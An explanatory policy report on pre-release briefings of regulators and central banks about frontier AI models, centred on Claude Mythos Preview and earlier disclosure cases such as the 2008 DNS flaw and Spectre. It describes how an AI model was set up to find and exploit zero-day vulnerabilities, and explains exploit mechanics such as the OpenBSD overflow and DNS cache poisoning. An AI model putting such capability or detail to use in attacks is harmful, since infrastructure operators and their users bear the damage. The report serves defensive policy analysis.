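# Briefing infrastructure regulators and central banks before frontier AI models are released

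## What a pre-release briefing is and who takes part

A pre-release briefing is an account of a frontier AI model's capabilities and risks that its developer gives to government officials before release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of the officials work in finance ministries, central banks and the agencies that look after critical infrastructure, rather than on AI. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as payments, power, water, health care and telecommunications. The US government's testing partnerships with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities with American officials.

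A briefing is a conversation, sometimes with documents. Attending one does not give officials access to the model or the power to hold back its release.

### Why software flaws concern the overseers of payments, power and water

Banks, grid operators and water utilities all run on software, and all software contains mistakes. Most are harmless. A mistake that an attacker can use is a vulnerability, and the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch for it exists. (The term reaches beyond software: the glossary entry NIST's *zero day attack*, from the US standards institute, covers hardware and firmware too.)

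Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, gives a small example. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It was a zero-day vulnerability while the maintainers did not know about it, and connecting in the way that triggered the crash was the exploit. Anthropic told the maintainers, who issued a patch. The patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and a utility that can rarely restart its control systems may run the old version for a long time.

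Finding such flaws used to take skills that few people have, which gave everyone else some protection. In April, Anthropic claimed that this protection was disappearing. It reported thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them found by the model without human steering. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Banks and power companies use the same software as everyone else, so a single flaw can expose hundreds of operators on the same day. This worries a body responsible for a whole sector more than a break-in at one firm.

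These are a developer's statements about its own product, and in April outsiders could check only part of them. Anthropic published technical details for some of the flaws that already had patches. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, which does not reveal the details but lets people confirm later that the company had them at the time. A regulator that wanted to know whether the unpatched flaws affected its sector could not find out from the public documents and had to ask.

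### Internal use, partner access, public release

Access to a model can widen in three stages. During internal use, only the developer's staff work with it. During partner access, the developer lets a limited set of chosen organisations use it, either before public release or instead of it. At public release, anyone can sign up to use the model or, if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model), download and run it.

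Mythos Preview went through the first two. According to the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The public learned of the model six weeks later, on April 7, by which time many partners had been using it for several weeks. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and Anthropic had given access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the general public.

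So "before release" can mean very different things. A briefing for bank supervisors in the last week of March would have come before the public knew anything, but possibly after the country's largest bank had begun working with the model. Official texts also measure from different points. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the US government's testing agreements of May 2026 as placing evaluation before public release. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts from an earlier point. Participating developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", which are organisations chosen with the government's help to receive a model early. The order applies to covered frontier models,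 those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. Thirty days before partner access might be several months before public release, or the model might never be released publicly.

The partner stage can also widen gradually. In October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, with the original partners moving into one of them. An organisation left out in April could have access by autumn without a public release in between.

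### The recipients and their powers

The bodies that receive briefings mostly have legal powers over banks, utilities and other government offices, and very little power over the developer. A briefing's usefulness to each body depends on what that body can do with the information in its own field.

The US Treasury is the lead agency for the security of the financial sector, officially its "sector risk management agency". An office of about 30 staff leads this work, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024). The Treasury gives financial firms classified and unclassified briefings, nominates people in the industry for security clearances, and chairs the committee in which financial regulators discuss the sector's security. If Treasury officials learn that a model can break into common banking software, they can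 warn the industry the next day, unless they have promised the developer confidentiality. As lead agency, the Treasury can recommend security measures, such as installing a patch, but cannot order banks to adopt them. Independent regulators set the rules for banks, although one bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury.

A central bank can do more because it has several roles. The Federal Reserve supervises banks, including some that are systemically important, meaning that regulators judge their failure could endanger the wider financial system. Its examiners inspect the banks, and if they find problems, the Fed may "use its authority to have the institution correct the situation", according to an archived explainer, *Beyond Monetary Policy*.

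The Fed is also the lender of last resort. The Atlanta Fed explains that the discount window, through which the Fed lends to banks against collateral, can relieve a shortage of cash in the banking system. The Fed also gives credit during the day to banks whose accounts with it fall below zero. If an attack stopped a large bank from sending payments at noon, the banks waiting for that money could borrow to cover the gap until it arrived, but the loans would not repair the large bank's software.

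Third, the Fed is an operator. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Reserve Bank Systems*, the regional Reserve Banks run the two Fedwire services, which banks use to settle payments and securities trades. The Fed can act on a warning about these systems without anyone else's consent. The Board also sets risk standards for certain private payment and clearing systems that a council of US regulators has designated as systemically important.

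The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the broadest remit but the weakest powers. It leads voluntary partnerships between government and industry across 16 sectors. Since private companies own much of the infrastructure, the results often depend on their willingness to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* points out. By statute, CISA shares threat information and warnings with public and private bodies. It can also issue orders such as binding operational directives, which DHS's *Binding Operational Directive 18-02* (2018) defines as compulsory directions to federal executive departments and agencies. These directives don't cover national security systems. When CISA (2026) issued new rules in June on how quickly to fix dangerous flaws, it noted that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack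 on those who have not installed it. The rules are binding for federal agencies but only advisory for organizations such as hospitals and water companies.

Other sectors have their own lead agencies. The Department of Energy leads for energy, according to the list reproduced in Industrial Cyber's *White House releases National Security Memorandum on critical infrastructure security and resilience*, and the Environmental Protection Agency leads for water. The lead agency is often separate from the sector regulator, which supervises the operators. In electricity, for example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including those for cybersecurity. A developer that briefs only the Department of Energy has not reached the people who can change the rules. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in the White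 House is partly responsible for coordinating these bodies.

AI testing institutes differ from other recipients because their staff can test a model directly. In 2026 the government renamed the American institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. Anyone can test a downloadable model without the developer's consent, but only after its weights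 are public.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe and holds no responsibility for release decisions. Its access before deployment rests on voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Reuters in August 2026 that this access extended to almost every frontier model from Western companies. Sandle, who interviewed him, reported that Britain would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, thinks the voluntary system already falls short. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's view that the testers have world-class skill but no connection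 to anyone who can act on what they find.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from different countries, mainly G20 members. It has no legal power over banks or developers, but one meeting with it reaches many authorities.

### From notice to approval

A developer can offer officials, or a law can secure for them, six different things:

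- Notice is a message that a model with certain abilities exists or is coming, with little detail.
- A briefing is an account of what the model can do, what could go wrong and what the developer intends to do about it.
- Early government access means that government bodies use the model themselves before partners or the public have it.
- Testing is the structured measurement of a model's abilities or safeguards by people outside the developer.
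- A say in who gets access means that officials help to choose the organisations that receive the model, or can object to them.
- Approval, also called licensing or preclearance, is a legal requirement that an authority consent before the developer may release the model.

An invented case shows how they differ. Suppose a company called Alder has been using a new model internally since March 1 and plans to give it to thirty partners on May 1 and to the public on July 1. On March 20, Alder's head of policy calls the treasury, the central bank and the infrastructure agency to tell them that a model with strong hacking skills will reach partners in May. They now have notice and can set aside time, but they could not yet tell a bank what to look for.

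On April 2, two Alder engineers spend an afternoon with the same officials. They explain that the model found serious flaws in a database program many banks use and wrote a working exploit for one of the flaws. The vendor expects to have a patch in three weeks. This is a briefing, and it comes before partner access. The central bank's supervisors can now plan to ask their banks which of them run that database, though they know only what Alder chose to tell them about the model.

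Early access begins on April 5, when a government security team gets accounts and uses the model to look for flaws in the treasury's own payment software. In the same week, the national AI institute tests the model on a series of simulated break-ins and finds that it succeeds more often than Alder's engineers had reported. Officials also have a say in who gets access, though Alder makes the final decision. They then notice that the list of thirty partners includes no supplier of water-treatment software and propose two, and Alder accepts one.

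Alder could have declined all of these steps and still released the model on schedule. But if the law required an authority's approval, Alder could not lawfully release the model on July 1 without it, however many briefings it had given.

In practice, officials often get one of the six without the others. The Irish Times reported in May 2026, citing two people familiar with the plan, that Anthropic had agreed to brief FSB members on what Mythos had found, when only about 40 organisations, mostly American, could use the model. Most of those authorities would therefore get a briefing but no access, after partners elsewhere had already begun using the model. The article also reports that Anthropic agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute the model more widely. This gave officials a say in who got access before any order provided for one. The June order then set out a voluntary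 way to arrange early access and choose partners jointly. It also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

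## Earlier practice: advance warning of software flaws, threats and new models

Long before Mythos Preview, researchers, software companies and governments had to decide whom to warn of a danger before the public heard of it. They had no settled procedure, and many of the complaints about the 2026 briefings first arose in these cases.

### The DNS repair of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a computer. An internet provider's name server looks up the number and stores it for a while in a cache. If an attacker plants a false number in the cache, customers who type the bank's correct address are sent to the attacker's computer.

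Forging a reply was hard because every lookup carries a random transaction number, one of 65,536, and the server accepts only a reply with the same number. An attacker who guessed wrong also had to wait until the stored answer expired before trying again. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that he could avoid the wait by making the server ask for addresses that did not exist (1.google.com, 2.google.com and so on), since each request gave him another guess. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), some of his test attacks took only ten seconds.

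The patch made servers also choose a random port, the numbered channel on which they wait for the reply. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, estimated that this multiplied the possibilities by about 2¹⁴. The attacker then has to guess one combination in 2¹⁶ × 2¹⁴, roughly a billion. The patch left the weakness in the design of DNS but made it much harder to exploit.

Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, who ran the nonprofit behind the most common DNS software. They gathered engineers from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft, along with people from the US government, at Microsoft's campus on March 31. Some flew in without knowing what the bug was. According to an article in a court exhibit on Justia, 16 vendors attended. The vendors agreed to release their patches on the same day, July 8, because attackers study patches to work out what they fix.

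The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University rather than a government agency, then contacted roughly 150 vendors. According to Faber, the team first sent a survey without details to find out who had written their own DNS software, and only afterwards sent the technical description and timetable. The vendors had 14 weeks from the March meeting to the patch.

The people warned early were mostly those who could write the patch. Most of the administrators who would have to install it learned of the flaw on July 8, at the same time as the attackers. ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008), published that day, reports that Kaminsky urged organisations to find every name server on their networks. He withheld the details of the flaw, which he planned to explain at a conference in early August, and asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days.

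The silence lasted 13 days. Administrators had to decide whether to alter a system on which everything else depended without being able to judge the danger, and the patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls. Two well-known researchers doubted in public that there was much to the story, until Kaminsky explained it to them on a call. Another, Halvar Flake, thought secrecy was doing more harm than good and published his own guess. On July 21 a full explanation appeared on a security firm's website. The firm took it down quickly, but copies had already spread. Attack code followed on July 23, and by July 30 Faber's team had confirmation of real attacks. (CircleID lists a report of possible attacks two days earlier.)

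Faber also measured how quickly people installed the patch, by checking network traffic for servers that still used a predictable port. Of the home connections he observed, 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend. Servers inside organisations were patched more slowly. The vulnerable share started at 62%, fell by about ten points in the first week and eight points a week after that, and levelled off at around 25% after a month. In August Kaminsky estimated that 30 to 40% of name servers across the internet still lacked the patch.

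Faber concluded that the long private phase had added very little risk, while the leak had allowed attacks before people had finished patching. His traffic data came from a limited set of networks, and he could not rule out that someone else had quietly found the flaw in the spring. Still, about 150 vendors had heard of the problem, and the details became public only after the patch was released.

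### Classified briefings for banks, 2012–13

During the attacks on American banks in 2012 and 2013, warnings went the other way, from the government to the operators. These were denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with traffic until customers cannot reach it. A bank cannot stop such an attack by patching its software, because the attack does not depend on a software flaw. The Justice Department later charged seven Iranians over a campaign that hit 46 companies, mostly financial, on more than 176 days between late 2011 and mid-2013.

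In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives and security officers one-day security clearances so they could join a classified video conference at FBI field offices about who was behind a series of attacks on online banking, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2013). In a written statement to the Senate, the FBI's Richard McFeely said that executives of more than 40 banks took part and that the FBI had worked with the Treasury (McFeely 2013, in *Cybersecurity*). The attacks had already been causing disruption for most of a year, so the briefing could help only with later attacks. McFeely also said that the bureau had been "terrible" at keeping targeted companies informed.

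A one-day clearance also limits how a bank can use what it learns. Gregory Wilshusen of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told American Banker that an employee with a clearance may be unable to pass the information on to colleagues. For example, an executive could learn which foreign group was attacking the bank but be unable to tell the engineer who ran its firewall.

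That engineer could use the internet addresses from which the attacks came, because a bank can block an address without knowing who is using it. Beers (2013), in *Cybersecurity*, told the same Senate committee that the Department of Homeland Security had given hundreds of thousands of these addresses to banks and their security contractors. The department also sent them to more than 120 international partners so that people abroad could clean the infected computers.

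In late 2014 the GAO asked more than 50 banks and other financial firms what they thought of government warnings about cyber threats. Their answers, reported in *Cyber Threats to Banks*, were mostly critical. The same information might arrive from the FBI, then the Federal Reserve, then the Secret Service and then Homeland Security, and staff had to read each version to see whether anything was new. Warnings often came late or with too little detail to act on. One bank's representative compared them to hearing that a criminal in a red hat might attack, without being told that he would go round the back of the building and force the door with a crowbar. Another said that banks needed usable data sooner, not more people with security clearances.

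Treasury officials replied that large banks had told them incomplete information was better than none. The intelligence agencies had a reason to withhold details of an attack, which can reveal how they learned of it. But the banks were asking about the method of attack, which an agency can sometimes describe without naming its source. In 2013 the Treasury had set up a group to get more of this material declassified, and the group had issued 36 circulars by the time of the GAO's report. In July 2015 the Treasury's deputy secretary, Sarah Bloom Raskin, was still pressing for faster declassification, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

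The banks' information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, used a simpler system, in which the sender of an alert gave it a colour. Red restricted the alert to a defined group, such as the people in a meeting. Amber restricted it to members, and green to members and partners such as the Treasury. White was for public information. Recipients knew from the colour whom they could tell, and nobody needed a security clearance.

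The Treasury's group also arranged classified briefings for financial regulators. Of the recipients of early warnings before 2020 described here, these regulators are the most similar to the supervisors who heard about Mythos in 2026. However, their briefings were about attackers, and the information came from intelligence and law enforcement rather than from the maker of a product.

### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

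Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that let one program read another's data, which is especially serious on cloud servers, where many customers share a machine. Google researchers reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The companies kept the flaws secret while they worked on repairs, and the public found out on January 3, 2018.

Intel told US-CERT, the federal team that issued public warnings about security problems, only on January 3, after the technology site The Register had begun to report on the flaws. The Gazette reported these details from letters that Intel, Alphabet and Apple sent to Congress. Intel said it had seen no need to inform the authorities because no hackers had used the flaws. That is a weak reason for silence, because nobody had seen an attack before July 2008 either, and Kaminsky had still brought in people from government at the first meeting.

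Intel had meanwhile told some of its customers about the flaws, reportedly including Chinese companies (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*, 2018). Senator Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable" that customers in China had known months before the US government (Bay News 9, 2018). A foreign customer might pass such knowledge to its government, which could use it for spying until the patches came out. There was no public evidence that this had happened. But large customers had to test the patches on their own machines, and some of the largest were Chinese, so Intel could not simply have left them out.

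Members of both houses of Congress asked about the secrecy. In January 2018, House leaders wrote to the heads of seven companies about what they called an "information embargo", according to the Benton Institute's *House Commerce Committee Leaders Demand Answers on Spectre and Meltdown Cyber Flaws* (2018). Senators wrote to 12 companies in February and held a hearing in July. The Senate committee's chairman, John Thune, said there that only IBM had reported contacting the government before January 3, and that no vendor had asked the CERT Coordination Center for help, as MeriTalk reported. The center, which had handled 150 vendors in 2008, had no part in coordinating the Spectre and Meltdown disclosure.

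The hearing did not resolve the problem that CyberScoop describes. Enough vendors must know about a flaw to repair it, but each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak before the patches are ready. Telling a government agency adds slightly to that risk, and agencies that cannot write processor code do not speed up the repair. They can, however, prepare their own systems and warn operators on the day the flaw becomes public. In 2018 they had to start from nothing on the day the news broke. No US law required Intel to report a design flaw to US-CERT. The bank incident rule and pipeline directives of 2021 later made some reporting compulsory, but for incidents rather than design flaws.

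### The NSA's Windows flaw, January 2020

Two years later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government agency that spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, discovered a flaw in how Windows 10 and recent Windows servers checked certain digital certificates. Computers use these certificates to verify that a program comes from the company named on it. An attacker could use the flaw to forge a certificate and make malicious software look like a trusted update.

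The NSA reported a flaw in Microsoft's software to the company rather than keeping it for its own use. When Microsoft released the patch on January 14, 2020, the agency took public credit, which it had not done before. It did not say how long it had known about the flaw, so outsiders cannot work out how much warning Microsoft had.

Accounts differ on who else knew. The day before the patch came out, the journalist Brian Krebs reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft had already sent it to branches of the US military and to companies that manage important internet infrastructure, under non-disclosure agreements. Microsoft did not confirm this, but said it gives some organisations advance versions of its updates for laboratory testing, under contracts that forbid installing them on working systems. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company could have received the patch early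 for testing without being allowed to protect itself with it. If Krebs's sources were right and the recipients could also install the patch, some operators were able to protect themselves before their competitors and most public utilities.

On the day of release, CISA ordered federal agencies to install the patch within ten business days. It only advised hospitals and banks to do the same. Outside researchers published working demonstrations of the attack within about two days, so an operator that took the full ten business days would have been exposed for more than a week.

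### Reporting and testing AI models, 2023–25

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The government would have learned about a dangerous model from these reports whether or not its developer wanted to disclose it. One of the order's examples was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which is close to how Anthropic described Mythos Preview two and a half years later.

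A company had to report what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, the company had to include any results on the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits for them. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence.

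Nobody could know in advance which models would turn out to be dangerous, so the order set a provisional threshold based on computing power. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 11 and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

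The duty applied "on an ongoing basis" and was not tied to a release date, so Commerce could learn of a model during its training, much earlier than anyone in the cases above. The order required reports but not approval.

But Commerce does not supervise banks or power companies, and the order's reporting section had no procedure for passing test results to the agencies that do. The order separately required agencies with authority over critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after that. It also gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial firms should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The assessments dealt mainly with the risks of operators using AI themselves, so a bank supervisor could complete one without learning that a particular new model was good at breaking into banks.

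President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, marks it as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The voluntary arrangements remained in place after the revocation. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and then CAISSI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Working with its British counterpart, the institute would test the models and suggest safety improvements to the companies.

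In practice this was a technical exercise. The two institutes jointly tested two models before their public release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI, including on cyber tasks. They published the results in November and December 2024, some weeks after each model's release. A regulator without a private channel to the institutes could not read about a model's hacking skills until then.

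In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on national-security testing. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security (including CISA) and Health, but not from the Treasury or the Federal Reserve. So before 2026 the American AI arrangements included testers, security agencies and one or two sector agencies, but had no regular place for bank supervisors.

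### Preparing for a capability that has no patch

In 2008, 2018 and 2020, the people who were warned early wrote a patch, tested it and released it, if possible on an agreed day. A patched computer is safe from that flaw no matter who learns about it later. Officials who are warned about a model that is good at finding flaws have no equivalent task. Its developer can report each flaw the model has found, as Anthropic did with the one in OpenBSD, and the old procedure works for those. But the model can then search the next version of the same software, and so can a rival's model a few months later.

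Restricting access to a model or training it to refuse dangerous requests helps prevent misuse, but neither removes the model's dangerous capabilities. Executive Order 14110 likewise counted such a model as dual-use even if it came with safeguards against misuse.

The old procedure is also slow for the number of flaws involved. Repairing a single DNS flaw took 14 weeks, two rounds of messages and about 150 vendors. In April 2026 Anthropic reported thousands of flaws. Most will be easier to repair than a weakness in the design of the internet, but vendors still have to receive, check and rank them, and many small software projects have only a few volunteers.

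A leaked description of a model's capability is also less dangerous than a leaked software flaw. Flake set out to reconstruct Kaminsky's flaw from public hints, and attackers had working code two days after the details came out. Someone who hears that an unreleased model can break into banking software still can't do it without the model. Officials can therefore share a description of a capability with banks and foreign regulators at much lower risk than a list of unpatched flaws. A briefing that includes both has to be kept as secret as the list.

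For this reason the bank attacks of 2012–13 may be the closest precedent, even though they did not involve newly found software flaws. Those banks could not remove the threat with a patch either. They wanted information they could hand to their engineers about how an attack would unfold and what had worked elsewhere. The government offered some of them a one-day clearance.

In 2018, senators objected that Intel's customers had known before the government did. An AI developer that gives partners access before it briefs officials invites the same objection. Even an early warning has to allow for how slowly operators act. A month after the DNS flaw made news around the world, many operators still had not installed the patch. The June 2026 order gives the government a head start of at most 30 days, and many of the flaws a model finds in that time will not yet have a patch.

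## The US briefings on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic briefed government officials about Mythos Preview. Separately, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large American banks about the model on April 7. The government has confirmed the warning to the banks. Most public information about Anthropic's briefings comes from the company itself, which has named few of the officials and given almost no dates.

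| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | Company |
| Probably March | Many partners start using the model | Company, which says only that this was "several weeks" before April 7 |
| No date given | Anthropic briefs senior US officials | Company; also one unnamed source |
| March 26 | After a leak, Anthropic confirms that it is testing the model | Press report of the company's confirmation |
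| About March 31 | Bessent and Vice President JD Vance hold a call with the heads of AI and security companies | Unnamed sources |
| By April 7 | Anthropic briefs CISA and the Commerce Department | Company |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | Public announcement |
| April 7 | Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs | Officials on the record; unnamed sources for most details |
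| By April 21 | The NSA has the model and CISA does not | Unnamed sources |
| By April 28 | Anthropic and OpenAI brief staff of a House committee | Press report |

### Anthropic's contacts with officials

On launch day, a company official said Anthropic had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official would not say whether these included the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was in court with the company over the label. A week later, a company official named CISA and NIST, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). The two lists are compatible because NIST, which houses CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Both come from the company, however, and neither CISA nor the department immediately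 answered Axios' questions on launch day.

Some agencies got access to the model as well as a briefing. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic thanks outside testers, "including government organizations", without naming them. CAISI was reportedly testing the model by April 21, and the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA, but the agency could not try the model. It got access only in June, an official and a second unnamed person told Defense One (2026).

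### Whether the Treasury or the Fed heard before the partners

No public evidence shows that Anthropic briefed the Treasury or the Federal Reserve before its partners had the model.

heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that the company had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". Taken literally, this means before partners got access, because giving a model to JPMorganChase is an external release. But the spokesperson may have meant the launch on April 7, and the quoted words do not mention the Treasury or the Fed. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) carries a Reuters story in which an unnamed source also said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before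 the release. Here too, "release" could mean either partner access or the April 7 launch.

For Bessent himself there is one earlier contact. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that he and Vance held a call with technology chiefs a week before the launch. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was on it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They discussed how secure AI models were and how to respond if the models came to favour attackers. CNBC had this from two unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment on the call. (The spokesperson did confirm a meeting with top officials "last Friday", according to heise online, which could mean April 3 or April 10.)

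The call came too late to settle the question in the Treasury's favour. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so if both accounts are right, they had it before Bessent and Amodei spoke. It is also doubtful that the call was a briefing on Mythos. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* gives the model's hacking ability as the reason for Vance's call, but it would have been odd for Amodei to give his main competitors technical details of an unreleased product. They already knew that the model existed, because an accidental leak had forced Anthropic to confirm it on March 26, twelve days before the formal announcement, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day.

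Bessent could also have learned about the model from colleagues. The Treasury told PYMNTS that it belonged to a White House-led taskforce that had been working with government and industry on AI security. If Anthropic briefed CISA in March, for example, the Treasury could have heard about the model without any contact with the company. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the bank meeting as "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper offers no evidence for it.

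The Treasury's leaders held a meeting about the model's hacking abilities on the day of the announcement, so they very probably knew about them before the public did. Powell very probably did too, though in his case no earlier call or meeting has come to light. How long either had known is not public.

### April 7: Project Glasswing and the bank meeting

Anthropic named 11 outside partners when it announced Project Glasswing on April 7, but did not list the 40 or more others. Press reports of "about 40" partners seem to count only the unnamed group. Anthropic's later *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the initial total at roughly 50.

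Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as searching their own code for flaws or staging practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. The company ran automatic checks for misuse but did not block the requests they flagged, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to attack. Anthropic therefore relied a good deal on the partners' honesty and on the partners' own security.

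On the same day, Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs at the Treasury. Bloomberg first reported the meeting on April 9. Early reports relied on unnamed sources, including the Reuters version preserved in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, soon confirmed the meeting to Fox News. He said that the bankers had been in town for other meetings and that Bessent had taken the opportunity to explain the cyber risks to them at the Treasury, with Powell present, as Claims Journal reported. On April 10 a Treasury spokesperson told PYMNTS that Bessent had convened the meeting to start a coordinated approach to AI and that more would follow. The Fed declined to comment.

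The guest list still comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. All the banks invited were systemically important. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the financial system, and that the meeting was not part of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters mentions anyone from Anthropic attending, so the bankers apparently heard about the model from officials who may never have used it.

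Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. JPMorgan was the only bank among the named Glasswing partners, and if it was one of the "many" that had started early, its engineers had already worked with the model for weeks and could have told the meeting more than the officials could. The other bank chiefs got their warning on the day the public heard the news. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley may soon have had access too, according to a Bloomberg report cited by heise online and again based on unnamed sources. The government had reportedly asked them to use the model to look for flaws.

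Hassett also said, according to Bloomberg, that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This is harder to reconcile with the company's account, because it suggests a temporary arrangement with the government. Anthropic described the restriction as its own decision, based on what the model could do, and said it had no plan to release this model generally. The two accounts may both be true if Anthropic decided first and then promised the White House to keep to its decision. Hassett's remark does not show that officials had any legal power over the release.

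### What Anthropic claimed

Nobody has published notes of the briefings. The best guide to what officials heard is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post that Anthropic published on April 7. Its main claim is that the model could find and then exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to.

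The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy threw out trivial findings. Anthropic employees without security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely before going to bed and had a working exploit the next morning.

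The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw shows how subtle the findings could be. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. It also compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another and checking the sign of the result, which works only if the two are less than 2³¹ apart. An attacker could report a stretch that started about 2³¹ away from the real data. The arithmetic then overflowed, and the same position counted as both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

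The run that found this cost less than $50. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the fairer figure is just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. A criminal group or a government could easily afford that.

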